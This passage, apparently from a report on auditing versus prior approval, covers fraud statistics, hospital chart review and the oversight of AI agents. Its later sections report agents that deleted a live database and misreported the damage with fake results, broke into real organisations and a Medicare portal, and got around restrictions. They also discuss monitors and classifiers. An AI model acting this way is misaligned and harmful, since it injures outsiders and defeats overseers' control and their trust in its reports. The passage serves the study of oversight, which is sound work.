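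Longer frauds also tend to involve more senior people. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months and cost $50,000, while those by owners and executives lasted 23 months and cost $475,000. At the employees' rate of about $6,300 a month, 23 months of theft would cost about $145,000. Most of the difference in losses therefore comes from how fast owners and executives steal. Their authority may also help them avoid detection.

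Of the organisations surveyed, 56% recovered none of their loss, 29% recovered part of it and 15% recovered all of it. If those with a partial recovery got back half on average, the average share recovered across all the organisations was about 30%, far below the 95% assumed for the retailer's refunds.

That difference matters if the retailer reviews every action after it runs. In the earlier example, where approvers catch 90% of bad plans, this review was cheaper than prior approval if the average harm was below about $4,900. With a recoverable share of 30%, the threshold drops to about $350. Recovery rates for money that thieves have had a year to spend tend to understate what can be recovered from refunds that an auditor questions within days, but the retailer should measure its own recoveries before relying on them.

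### Why the link between monitoring and losses is a correlation

ACFE also compared organisations that had a particular control when the fraud occurred with those that did not.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring and analysis | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
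| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 months | 12 months |

ACFE mostly describes these controls as "associated with" lower losses, but it also calls the first three the most effective. The median loss was also half as large at organisations with a code of conduct, but the code is unlikely to have halved it by itself. Organisations with a code probably differ from those without one in other ways, as do organisations that monitor their data. For example, 58% of organisations with at least 100 employees monitored their data, compared with 17% of smaller ones, and the larger organisations were more likely to have each of the other controls in the survey.

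The survey's selection of cases is another problem. Each investigator described the largest case they had investigated in the period, and undiscovered frauds are missing. Suppose 100 companies with monitoring and 100 without each suffer one fraud. In both groups, 60 frauds cost $20,000 and 40 cost $200,000. If the companies without monitoring discover only the large frauds, their median reported loss is $200,000. If those with monitoring discover all of theirs, their median is $20,000. Monitoring would appear to have cut losses by 90%, although both groups lost the same amount.

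Monitoring may still reduce losses, since a fraud stopped early has less time to grow. The study of hospital audits is better evidence than ACFE's survey that checks change behaviour, because the differences in audit rates came from the auditing firms rather than from the hospitals' own choices, whereas each organisation in the survey chose its own controls.

### Reading every transaction

Peer-reviewed work on continuous auditing has shown that software can read a complete set of records. *Design and Implementation of Continuous Monitoring and Auditing in SAP* presents a prototype for SAP, a widely used business system, and applies it to supplier payments from a large international manufacturer. The prototype looks for fraudulent payments to shell companies and false billing through suppliers who are not part of the scheme. It displays the results as several linked charts because a long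 list of exceptions would overwhelm an auditor. The aim was to show that the method is workable, not that it reduces losses.

Automated analysis is already common. In ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, 82% of organisations used at least one kind of data analysis against fraud. The most common techniques were searches for unusual transactions and fixed rules that raise red flags. Roughly half of organisations used each. Use of most techniques had stayed level or fallen slightly over two years.

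Automated monitoring was the first to detect only about 3% of the frauds in ACFE's main survey, although 49% of the victims had some form of proactive data monitoring. Even if all of those detections were at victims with monitoring, it came first in only about 6% of their cases. These figures may understate the value of monitoring, because investigators might credit an internal auditor who followed up an alert, and the survey doesn't count frauds that monitoring deterred. But they don't support the idea that reading every transaction finds most fraud.

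AI can raise the sampling fraction q to 100% at little cost, but a company still has to measure the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates, for example with the planted errors and repeat checks described earlier. A company with many branches could test whether monitoring reduces losses by switching it on in a randomly chosen half and examining equal samples of transactions from both halves in the same way. Frauds in both halves would then have the same chance of being discovered, which is not guaranteed in ACFE's survey.

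## Retrospective case review in medicine

Hospitals also need to find errors that nobody has reported, and they can't avoid the problem by approving every decision in advance. A doctor may change a dose, order a scan and send a patient home within an hour. A second doctor would have to examine the patient and read the record before approving each decision. That could take as long as making the decision, and the patient might get worse while waiting. Hospitals therefore reserve prior approval for decisions that someone can check quickly from paperwork, such as a prescription. They leave most others to trained staff and review some cases later.

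### From Codman's cards to the morbidity and mortality conference

In the early 1900s Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital, proposed recording how each operation turned out on an *end-result card*. According to *Quality Improvement Focused Morbidity and Mortality Rounds*, the card would describe any errors, and a committee would follow up the results. Many doctors resisted because they did not want outsiders involved. The cards also made each surgeon's results public, and *Evolving from Morbidity and Mortality to a Case-based Error Reduction Conference* describes this as a system for assigning blame.

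Codman's idea helped shape the *morbidity and mortality conference*, a regular meeting where doctors discuss patients who died or suffered complications. American programmes that train specialists have had to hold these conferences since 1983. Formats vary, but a doctor typically presents the case and colleagues ask what the staff knew at each point and what they could have done differently.

*At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, a review of 38 articles, compares conferences in different specialties. Surgeons mostly met weekly and other specialists monthly. Among the 25 articles on surgery, 72% described conferences that discussed complications, 52% deaths, and only 12% cases chosen for their teaching value. Nine of the ten articles on non-surgical specialties mentioned recommendations for improvement, which were less common in surgery.

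A conference usually comes too late to help the patient under discussion, but it can expose a type of error that affects other patients. If a patient with kidney disease bled because the ward's standard dose of a blood thinner was too high, doctors can lower the dose for later patients with the same disease, but only if they recognise that the dose was the cause. This is harder because conferences often rely on memory, focus on individual performance, and treat each case separately from similar earlier ones.

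### Charts drawn at random

Conferences choose cases because something went wrong, so they can't show how often things go wrong. For that, reviewers need a random sample. Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991), in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, drew 31,429 records of patients who had left 51 hospitals in New York State in 1984. They looked for *adverse events*, which they defined as injuries caused by medical care that lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled on leaving. This project, the Harvard Medical Practice Study, reviewed the records in two stages:

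1. Nurses and medical-records analysts screened 30,195 records for warning signs and flagged 7,817.
2. Two doctors independently read each flagged record that was still available, 7,743 in all. They rated how confident they were that treatment had caused an injury and that the care was negligent, meaning below the standard expected of doctors.

The screening spared the doctors about three-quarters of the reading. Supervisors rescreened 1% of the records and found that the first screeners had flagged 89% of those they should have.

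Brennan and colleagues estimated that 3.7% of hospital stays involved an adverse event (95% confidence interval 3.2% to 4.2%). Negligence caused 27.6% of these events, and 13.6% of the events led to death. In a companion paper, Leape, Brennan and Laird (1991) identified management errors in 58% of the adverse events. The other 42% included harms that an approver could hardly have predicted, such as an allergic reaction to a drug the patient had never taken before. A count of injuries therefore doesn't estimate p, the share of bad plans, because it includes harm from reasonable decisions and leaves out bad decisions that did no harm.

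Random samples are inefficient for finding rare, serious events. By the Harvard estimates, about one hospital stay in 200 ended in a death to which medical care had contributed. Reviewers who read 20 random records a month at a hospital would see about one such death a year. A conference that discusses every death in the hospital would cover nearly all of them, but it would miss patients who received the wrong drug and recovered.

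### How the Global Trigger Tool works

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit organisation, adapted two-stage review for hospitals that can spare only a few hours a month. Griffin and Resar (2009), in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, give the procedure:

1. Every two weeks, the hospital randomly draws ten records of adults who stayed at least a day.
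2. Two reviewers, usually nurses or pharmacists, separately search each record for *triggers*, which are clues to possible harm. Examples are a return to hospital within 30 days and a test showing that the blood clots far too slowly. They spend no more than 20 minutes on a record.
3. When they find a trigger, they read the nearby notes to see whether the patient was harmed. Slow clotting counts only if it led to harm such as bleeding.
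4. They rate any harm on a five-category scale from temporary harm to death.
5. They compare their findings and agree on a list, and a doctor makes the final decision on each event.
6. The hospital plots the number of events per 1,000 patient-days over time.

Griffin and Resar introduced the time limit because reviewers tended to pick the short, easy records, which would have made the sample unrepresentative. The limit also means that two people reading 20 records need at most 13 hours and 20 minutes a month, plus meetings.

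Reviewers count harm whether or not anyone could have prevented it, but they leave out harm from a failure to give needed treatment. For example, they count a stroke caused by a blood thinner but not one that happened after doctors failed to treat high blood pressure.

The hospital must wait at least 30 days after each patient leaves to see whether the patient comes back. The detection lag L is therefore more than a month, too long to help most of the patients in the sample. Small samples also vary a lot. If a third of all patients suffer an adverse event, a sample of ten will contain between one and six of them about 96% of the time, so the hospital needs many samples to detect an improvement. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a Swedish hospital where reviewers read 20 records a month for four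 years, 960 in all.

### How much voluntary reports miss

Many hospitals instead count the incidents that staff report, or use software to search the diagnosis codes in discharge records. *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared these methods on the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals. At one hospital, a team led by doctors also read everything available on each patient, to provide a standard for measuring detection rates.

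| Method | Events found at three hospitals | Share of patients with an event whom it identified, one hospital | Share of patients without an event whom it cleared, one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Patient Safety Indicators (a government set of codes) | 35 | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% | 100% |
| Utah/Missouri codes (a broader set) | – | 46.6% | 90.1% |

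The first three counts add up to 393, the total number of events. Either no two of these methods found the same event, or Classen and colleagues credited each event to only one method. If the methods didn't overlap, the Trigger Tool missed four of the eight events that contributed to a death. If each event was credited only once, the other methods may have found more events than their counts show.

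IHI partly funded the study, and all its authors had links to IHI. Even so, the detection rates at the one hospital are strong evidence against relying on voluntary reports. They are consistent with an earlier review, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, which concluded that voluntary reports capture about 4% of what trigger-based review finds.

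Classen and colleagues found adverse events in 33.2% of hospital stays, about nine times the Harvard rate, but they counted much milder harm. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that care had become more dangerous, and an error rate means little unless readers know what was counted as an error.

### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers often disagree about whether doctors could have avoided the harm. To test reviewers' consistency, Brennan and colleagues had a second team re-review 318 records. The table compares the two reviews on negligence.

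| | Other review found no negligence | Other review found negligence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review found no negligence | 293 | 12 | 305 |
| One review found negligence | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Total | 302 | 16 | 318 |

The two reviews agreed on whether there was negligence in 297 records, or 93.4%. Negligence was so rare that two teams picking records at random would also have agreed on most of them. One review found negligence in 4.1% of records and the other in 5.0%. At those rates, two teams choosing at random would both mark 91.1% of records as not negligent and 0.2% as negligent, agreeing on 91.3% in total.

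*Kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. For negligence it is (0.934 − 0.913)/(1 − 0.913), or 0.24. Kappa tends to be low for rare findings, but the raw numbers also show poor agreement. Of the 25 records in which at least one review found negligence, both found it in only four. Kappa was much higher, at 0.61, for whether an adverse event had occurred.

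Studies of preventability have similar results. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a study of patients who died in hospital, reports good agreement on whether an adverse event had occurred but only fair agreement on whether it was preventable. *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* reports a kappa of 0.53 to 0.55 for separating preventable from unpreventable adverse drug events. Kappa fell to between 0.30 and 0.40 when reviewers also had to separate "definitely" from "probably" preventable events.

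Reviewers can agree more often if they reconsider their ratings. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, a Canadian study, kappa for pairs of reviewers rose from 0.14–0.33 to 0.62–0.76 after they rated the cases again. But higher agreement doesn't prove they were right, since one reviewer may have deferred to another.

Unreliable verdicts can still produce a usable estimate of a rate. The two Harvard reviews differed on which records showed negligence, but their totals were similar, 13 and 16. A hospital could use either total to track its care over time, but one review would be much weaker grounds for disciplining a doctor. Likewise, the retailer shouldn't treat its auditors' verdicts as correct when measuring how many bad plans its approvers miss, unless it has checked that the auditors agree with each other.

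### Judging a decision by its outcome

Reviewers who agree may also share a bias. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient had been injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that changed only the outcome, making a temporary injury permanent or a permanent one temporary. The anaesthetists judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent.

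Baron and Hershey (1988) had found this *outcome bias* in judgments of medical decisions and gambles. In one of their cases, which *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* reuses for a replication, a 55-year-old man with heart pain considers a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. If the higher figure applies to patients who survive the operation, he can expect 13.8 more years with surgery (0.92 × 15) and ten without. Whether he then lives or dies doesn't change how good the decision was. Participants still rated the thinking behind decisions as better when the outcome was good, even though those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't count.

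Experienced supervisors also rate the same decision lower when the patient does badly. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* reports a 2023 experiment at a Dutch medical centre in which 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10, with 5 or below meaning insufficient performance. The versions of each case differed only in the last sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. The average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

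Outcome bias may have affected the Harvard results too. Reviewers attributed 22% of the mildest injuries to negligence, but 51% of the deaths. Negligent care may well cause more serious harm, but Caplan and colleagues' experiment suggests that reviewers would report some such difference even if the care had been equally good.

AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety website run by the US government, recommends hiding the outcome from reviewers. A conference can hardly do this, because the death or complication is the reason for discussing the case. Hiding the outcome is easier with a random sample, which includes patients who recovered.

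Permanently hiding the outcome would also discard evidence, since an auditor often needs the outcome to recognise an error. An auditor can get the benefits of both hiding and seeing the outcome by judging the decision first. The retailer's auditor, for example, could read the information the agent had when it proposed a refund, record a verdict, and only then check whether the parcel had arrived.

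### Rereading scans

Radiologists can reread a scan without reconstructing what the first doctor saw. In many hospitals, a trainee reads scans at night, the emergency team acts on that preliminary report, and a senior radiologist rereads the scans in the morning. Every scan is therefore reviewed, but a few hours after the first reading. The hospital can call a patient back if the trainee missed a broken wrist, but the morning review may come too late to help a patient with a missed brain bleed.

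In the United States, many departments have also used the American College of Radiology's RADPEER programme. *Quality care and safety know no borders* explains that when a patient has a new scan, the radiologist compares it with the previous one and scores the earlier report for agreement from 1 to 4. Departments can also pick scans at random for a second reading. According to *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations*, the two readings typically differ in less than 10% of cases, and most of the differences are clinically unimportant. In one study, fewer than 1% of ultrasound examinations had an important discrepancy.

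These rates measure how often doctors disagree, not how often a patient's treatment changes, so they can't show how much patients gain from a second reading. Agreement is also a weak test of accuracy, because two radiologists can miss the same tumour. Departments use it because comparing every reading with the patient's eventual diagnosis would take too long and need too many staff, as *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* explains.

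Rereading randomly chosen scans takes a lot of time for what it finds. Reviewing 5% of the scans of just five types would take a skilled radiologist more than 60 hours a year. If important discrepancies occur in fewer than 1% of scans, 100 rereadings would on average find fewer than one case worth discussing. The reviewer usually knows who wrote the first report, and a junior doctor may hesitate to mark down a superior. The score also doesn't measure the work of the technician who took the images.

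Many departments have therefore moved to *peer learning*, in which colleagues discuss selected, instructive cases. *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* describes a department where radiologists submit cases, some required and some voluntary, and a committee reviews them every month. The department intends the process to teach rather than punish, which should make people more willing to submit their own mistakes. But a department that stops random scoring loses its estimate of how often its radiologists err. Scoring a small random sample alongside the selected cases would still provide an estimated error rate, as random audits do for a tax office.

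### Whether audits change practice

The best evidence on whether retrospective review improves care comes from trials of *audit and feedback*, in which someone measures clinicians' work against a standard and shows them the results. The latest update of *Audit and feedback*, a review by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, includes 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020. In most of them, the goal was to change how doctors prescribe drugs or order tests.

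Across 177 trials that compared audit and feedback with a control group, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. If 60% of patients had been getting the recommended drug, about 63% would get it afterwards. A quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline, and another quarter showed gains of at least 8.6 points. The average was higher when larger trials were given more weight, at 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

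The gains were larger where initial performance was poor. They were also larger when clinicians saw their own results rather than their team's, compared themselves with the best performers, heard from a colleague they knew, or got a plan for improving. These patterns come mostly from comparisons between trials, so other differences between the trials may explain some of them. Contrary to expectations, effects were smaller when feedback was repeated.

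Feedback was rarely the only change, as more than half of the groups in the trials also received education. The trials measured what clinicians did, and better prescribing doesn't always make patients healthier. This kind of feedback works mainly by informing people, whereas the Medicare audits of hospital stays described earlier could require hospitals to repay money, which gave them a stronger reason to respond.

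The median improvement in the Cochrane review fell from 7 points in a 2003 version to 4.3 in a later one with 140 trials. This doesn't prove that audits have become less effective, since newer trials may have studied clinicians who were already doing well. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* criticises the field because successive reviews kept concluding that feedback usually brings small gains, without settling when it works best.

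### Findings that lead to no change

The main criticism of case review is that hospitals find problems and then do little about them. According to *Investigators are human too*, the overwhelming majority of recommendations after serious incidents are weak, such as reminders, rewritten policies and more training. Suppose a nurse sets a drug pump to ten times the right dose. A reminder prevents a repeat only if the next nurse remembers it at the right moment, while a pump that blocks such a dose works even when the nurse is tired.

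*The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* acknowledges that there is no definitive evidence that morbidity and mortality conferences achieve their aims, and explains that nobody can separate a meeting's effect from everything else that affects patients. That is a fair reason not to call the conferences useless, but the same argument would justify any practice whose effects nobody can measure. The feedback trials are a better defence of the conferences, because they show that reviewing past work can change what clinicians do, especially when the findings come with a plan.

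Another reply is that weak follow-up is a correctable fault in how hospitals use reviews. Codman wanted a committee to follow up his cards for this reason. A hospital can make a named person responsible for each recommendation and use random chart reviews to see whether the harm it was meant to prevent becomes less common.

A company may find it easier to act on what it learns about an AI agent, because one software change applies to every later case, while a hospital has to retrain its staff one by one. But the company can still choose a weak remedy, such as adding an instruction for the agent to take care with split orders, which is much like sending nurses a reminder. A rule in the payment software that rejects a second delivery refund on the same order is a stronger remedy, more like the redesigned pump.

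## AI agents in use: logs, incidents and legal requirements

Hospitals that use the Global Trigger Tool review 20 records a month, while a company that supplies an AI model can use software to review a million of the model's actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 randomly chosen *tool calls*, the single steps in which an agent runs a command, opens a file or sends a message. The calls came from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude classified each call from its context. The researchers could not read the data for privacy reasons, but they tested the classifications on internal data where possible.

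| What Claude judged | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The action appears irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |
| A person appears to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The agent appears to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval | 80% |

If the retailer's agent matched the first figure, eight of its 1,000 daily actions would be irreversible. A person could read those in 16 minutes, so approving only the irreversible actions would take little time.

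The true share of irreversible actions could be far from 0.8%, because small labelling errors matter a lot when something is rare. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.4% of the reversible actions as irreversible, about half of the 0.8% would be mistakes. If it recognised only half of the irreversible ones, the true share could be 1.6%. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where version histories make many actions easy to undo. An agent that mostly writes to customers would have a much higher share.

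The 0.8% figure is also a share of individual steps rather than whole tasks. If each step had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of 100-step tasks would include at least one irreversible step. Irreversible steps probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower that percentage.

Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound. Manual checks nearly always confirmed Claude's classification when it found no person involved in a call, but Claude sometimes found a person where there was none. A person can also be involved "in some way" without approving the action. However, some customers may have people review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

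### From approving to watching

Anthropic also studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

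The interruptions are weak evidence that watching prevents harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others interrupted because they had received enough help. The study also does not measure how much harm occurred under either style of supervision.

By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point disabled permission checks or told the software not to ask again about a type of command, according to Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks disabled. A company that relies on its staff to approve commands would need to check their settings as well as their responses to approval prompts.

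### Harm in flagged sessions

In the same announcement, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how much harm the agent did, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 means damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

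Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained harm with a severity of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested. Among flagged sessions in auto mode, where a classifier checks the commands, 2.4% did. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, and it is consistent with the study in which testers approved most of the planted commands.

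However, these are shares of flagged sessions, and the flagging alone could create such a gap. In the invented example below, serious harm is equally common under both checks.

| | People approve | Classifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 10 | 10 |
| Other flagged sessions | 149 | 407 |
| Serious harm as a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

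The software may have flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, because auto mode allows longer stretches of work, with more activity that could trigger a flag. If it instead flagged fewer, the published comparison would understate the classifier's advantage. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or the share flagged.

Users chose their own mode, which could explain part of the gap. Developers who work on live databases, where mistakes do more damage, may prefer to approve commands by hand. Standing permissions, which let commands run without asking the user, could also explain part of it. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions, so its classifier checks commands that they would otherwise let through. If Anthropic counted sessions with such permissions as manually approved, some of the harm in those sessions may have come from commands that nobody was asked to approve.

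The grading could also make the classifier look better than it is. Most of the classifier's known misses came from mistaking a user's words for consent. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will label those harmful actions as requested by the user and leave them out of the 2.4%.

A fairer test would assign the two modes at random and draw equal samples from each mode's sessions, flagged or not. People who did not know which mode was used could then grade some of the sampled sessions. This test would still compare two forms of prior approval, so it would not show how well a sampled audit would have worked.

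### A deleted database

Published incidents include details that these rates leave out, but they are a biased sample because stopped plans rarely make the news. One exception comes from inside Anthropic, where the classifier blocked commands that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Knowing how an incident ended can also make a missing check seem more obviously necessary than it was, as in the reviews of medical cases.

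In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The deletion happened during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, discovered the deletion himself on the ninth day of his trial of the agent, according to Tom's Hardware.

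Lemkin had asked for prior approval, instructing the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). But the agent could fail to follow that instruction, and no software held the command until he answered. An enforced approval step would have let him stop it. He probably would have, since he had forbidden all changes, although someone who had already approved 50 commands that day might not have.

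An audit would have added little, because Lemkin noticed the loss and could repair it. The agent wrongly said the deletion was permanent. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's guide already described a rollback that covers database changes. The agent also reportedly produced fake data and test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry. An auditor who relied on the agent's account could have been wrong about the damage and about how much data could be recovered.

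Replit's chief executive promised to separate development databases from live ones and to improve the rollback. The separation limits what an agent can damage and a better rollback raises r, even if nobody reads the agent's commands.

### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The models were taking part in exercises where they had to find hidden data on simulated computers. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, describes what each model did:

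- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and opened a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 online targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the system was real.

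The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in on 21 July, and found all three cases on 24 July. It notified the organisations three days later. Two had not noticed the incidents, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The organisations could replace stolen credentials, but nobody could undo what the models had already done with them. In the package case, for example, Claude had used a security company's credentials to get further into that company's systems.

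A small random audit would probably have missed these incidents, which occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. A 5% sample, read by perfect auditors, would have had a 26% chance of including at least one. If those 7,050 runs had been clean, the auditors could have concluded with 95% confidence (by the rule of three) only that fewer than one run in 2,350 was bad, while the actual rate was one in 23,500. By reading every run, Anthropic found both the incidents and their common cause, so it could fix the whole error class.

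Someone who approved each command might not have done much better. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that neither it nor its testing partner knew about the open connection. An approver would have started from the same false premise as the model, that the test had no internet access, and could have mistaken the attack on the real company for part of the exercise. The package upload would have been easier to question, because uploading to a public library requires an internet connection. Blocking outside connections and testing the block beforehand would have protected all three organisations without anyone judging a command.

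### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | at most 54 days |
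| From that record to OpenAI's email to the responsible agency | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| From the email to the agency's confirmation of the weakness | 10 to 15 September | 5 days |

OpenAI found the break-in through a retrospective review of billions of runs. The two later stages would still have taken 34 days if OpenAI had found the break-in on the day it happened. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. OpenAI told the government that it had spent the time before the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

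The known harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had opened patient records. Nobody can reverse the disclosure, but the agency could fix the weakness once it knew about it. Until then, someone else might have exploited it. When an agent harms an outsider, the detection lag L has to include the time it takes to warn them.

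The agent's task was to research public spending on medicine, so a person who approved that plan would have had no reason to expect a break-in. The time to stop the agent was later, when the website refused its request and it looked for another way to get the data. Requiring approval for each step could have caught this, and so could a rule that stops the agent after such a refusal until a person responds.

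### Judging a session as a whole

In July 2026, before it found the Medicare break-in, OpenAI reported similar trouble with a model built to work alone for long periods. The company had given some staff limited access to the model, then paused that access because the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

In one case, the model posted a new technique on a public website, even though its user had told it to post results only in the company's internal chat. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but others had already seen the technique, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cite it.

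OpenAI built new tests from these failures and trained the model to keep following its instructions, which it had done less reliably as sessions grew longer. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session so far. The monitor can halt the work and alert the user if it finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then restored limited access.

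Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from their combination. Suppose the retailer's agent looks up a customer's address, adds it to the notes on an order, and shares the order with an outside seller. The retailer allows each step, but together they give the seller a private address. A reviewer who sees only the last step sees an ordinary order being shared. OpenAI found that a persistent model can learn what an approval system overlooks and reach a forbidden result through steps that each look acceptable.

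A session monitor audits the steps an agent has already run and can block later ones. If it detects the pattern once the address is in the notes and halts the agent before the agent shares the order, the address stays private. But if the monitor takes a minute and the agent shares the order in five seconds, the stranger gets the address. A company can avoid this timing problem by holding each irreversible step until the monitor has checked the steps before it.

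The evidence that OpenAI's monitor works is thin. OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It gives no counts and describes everything the safeguards missed as low in severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine, but it timed out before running. The low rating seems to reflect the harm observed rather than M, the harm the command could have done.

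OpenAI also says it has seen no serious evasion since it restored access several weeks earlier. The Medicare break-in had gone unnoticed for a month at that point. The agent involved may not have been under this monitor, but the example shows that finding no problems can be weak evidence that there were none.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires oversight and record-keeping for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Only one of the duties below requires people to approve individual decisions.

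| Duty | What the act requires | Prior approval of each decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | The people in charge can understand the system, override its output and stop it | No |
| Biometric identification | Two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Yes |
| Logging | The system automatically records events, and companies keep the logs they control for at least six months | No |

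None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force that July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the act lists, including hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The two-person rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database, but not a phone that checks its owner's face. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where they consider the rule disproportionate. If each checker independently recognises 60% of false matches, the two together stop 84%. The gain is smaller if the second checker relies on the first one's judgement, which is presumably why the act requires separate checks.

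The logging duty makes an audit possible but does not specify what fraction to sample. The act separately requires suppliers to monitor how their systems perform in use, but leaves much of the method to them. Six months of logs would have covered the break-ins described above, which the companies found within about four months. That period would be too short for many of the frauds in ACFE's survey, half of which lasted at least a year.

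Shi and DiFranzo argue that a log is only evidence, and that accountability also needs someone with the power to question an action and demand a correction. Of the 63 sources they examined, 37 clearly described records of what the agent did, two described a way to recover from a mistake, and one described how people could challenge an action. These counts concern documentation rather than practice.

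The retailer's refunds are not among the EU's high-risk uses, so the act does not require it to approve them in advance instead of auditing them afterwards. Anthropic thinks laws in general should avoid requiring people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would prefer rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, and its usage data show what experienced users prefer rather than what prevents harm. The study with planted commands is better evidence for Anthropic's position, because it measured how much approvers missed.

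Australia is moving towards compulsory reporting. After a review of the Medicare break-in, the government accepted 18 recommendations, including a new regulator and a deadline for reporting breaches and other harm caused by AI, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It has not decided how long companies will have to report, and it is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from causing such harm. In December 2026, Information Age reported that the government planned to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

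A duty to report can discourage auditing, because a company that searches its logs may find something that leads to a penalty. The review's recommendations would reduce this problem by giving companies some protection from penalties if they report promptly. Requiring a minimum amount of auditing would also help, because a company could not then avoid the duty by leaving its logs unread.
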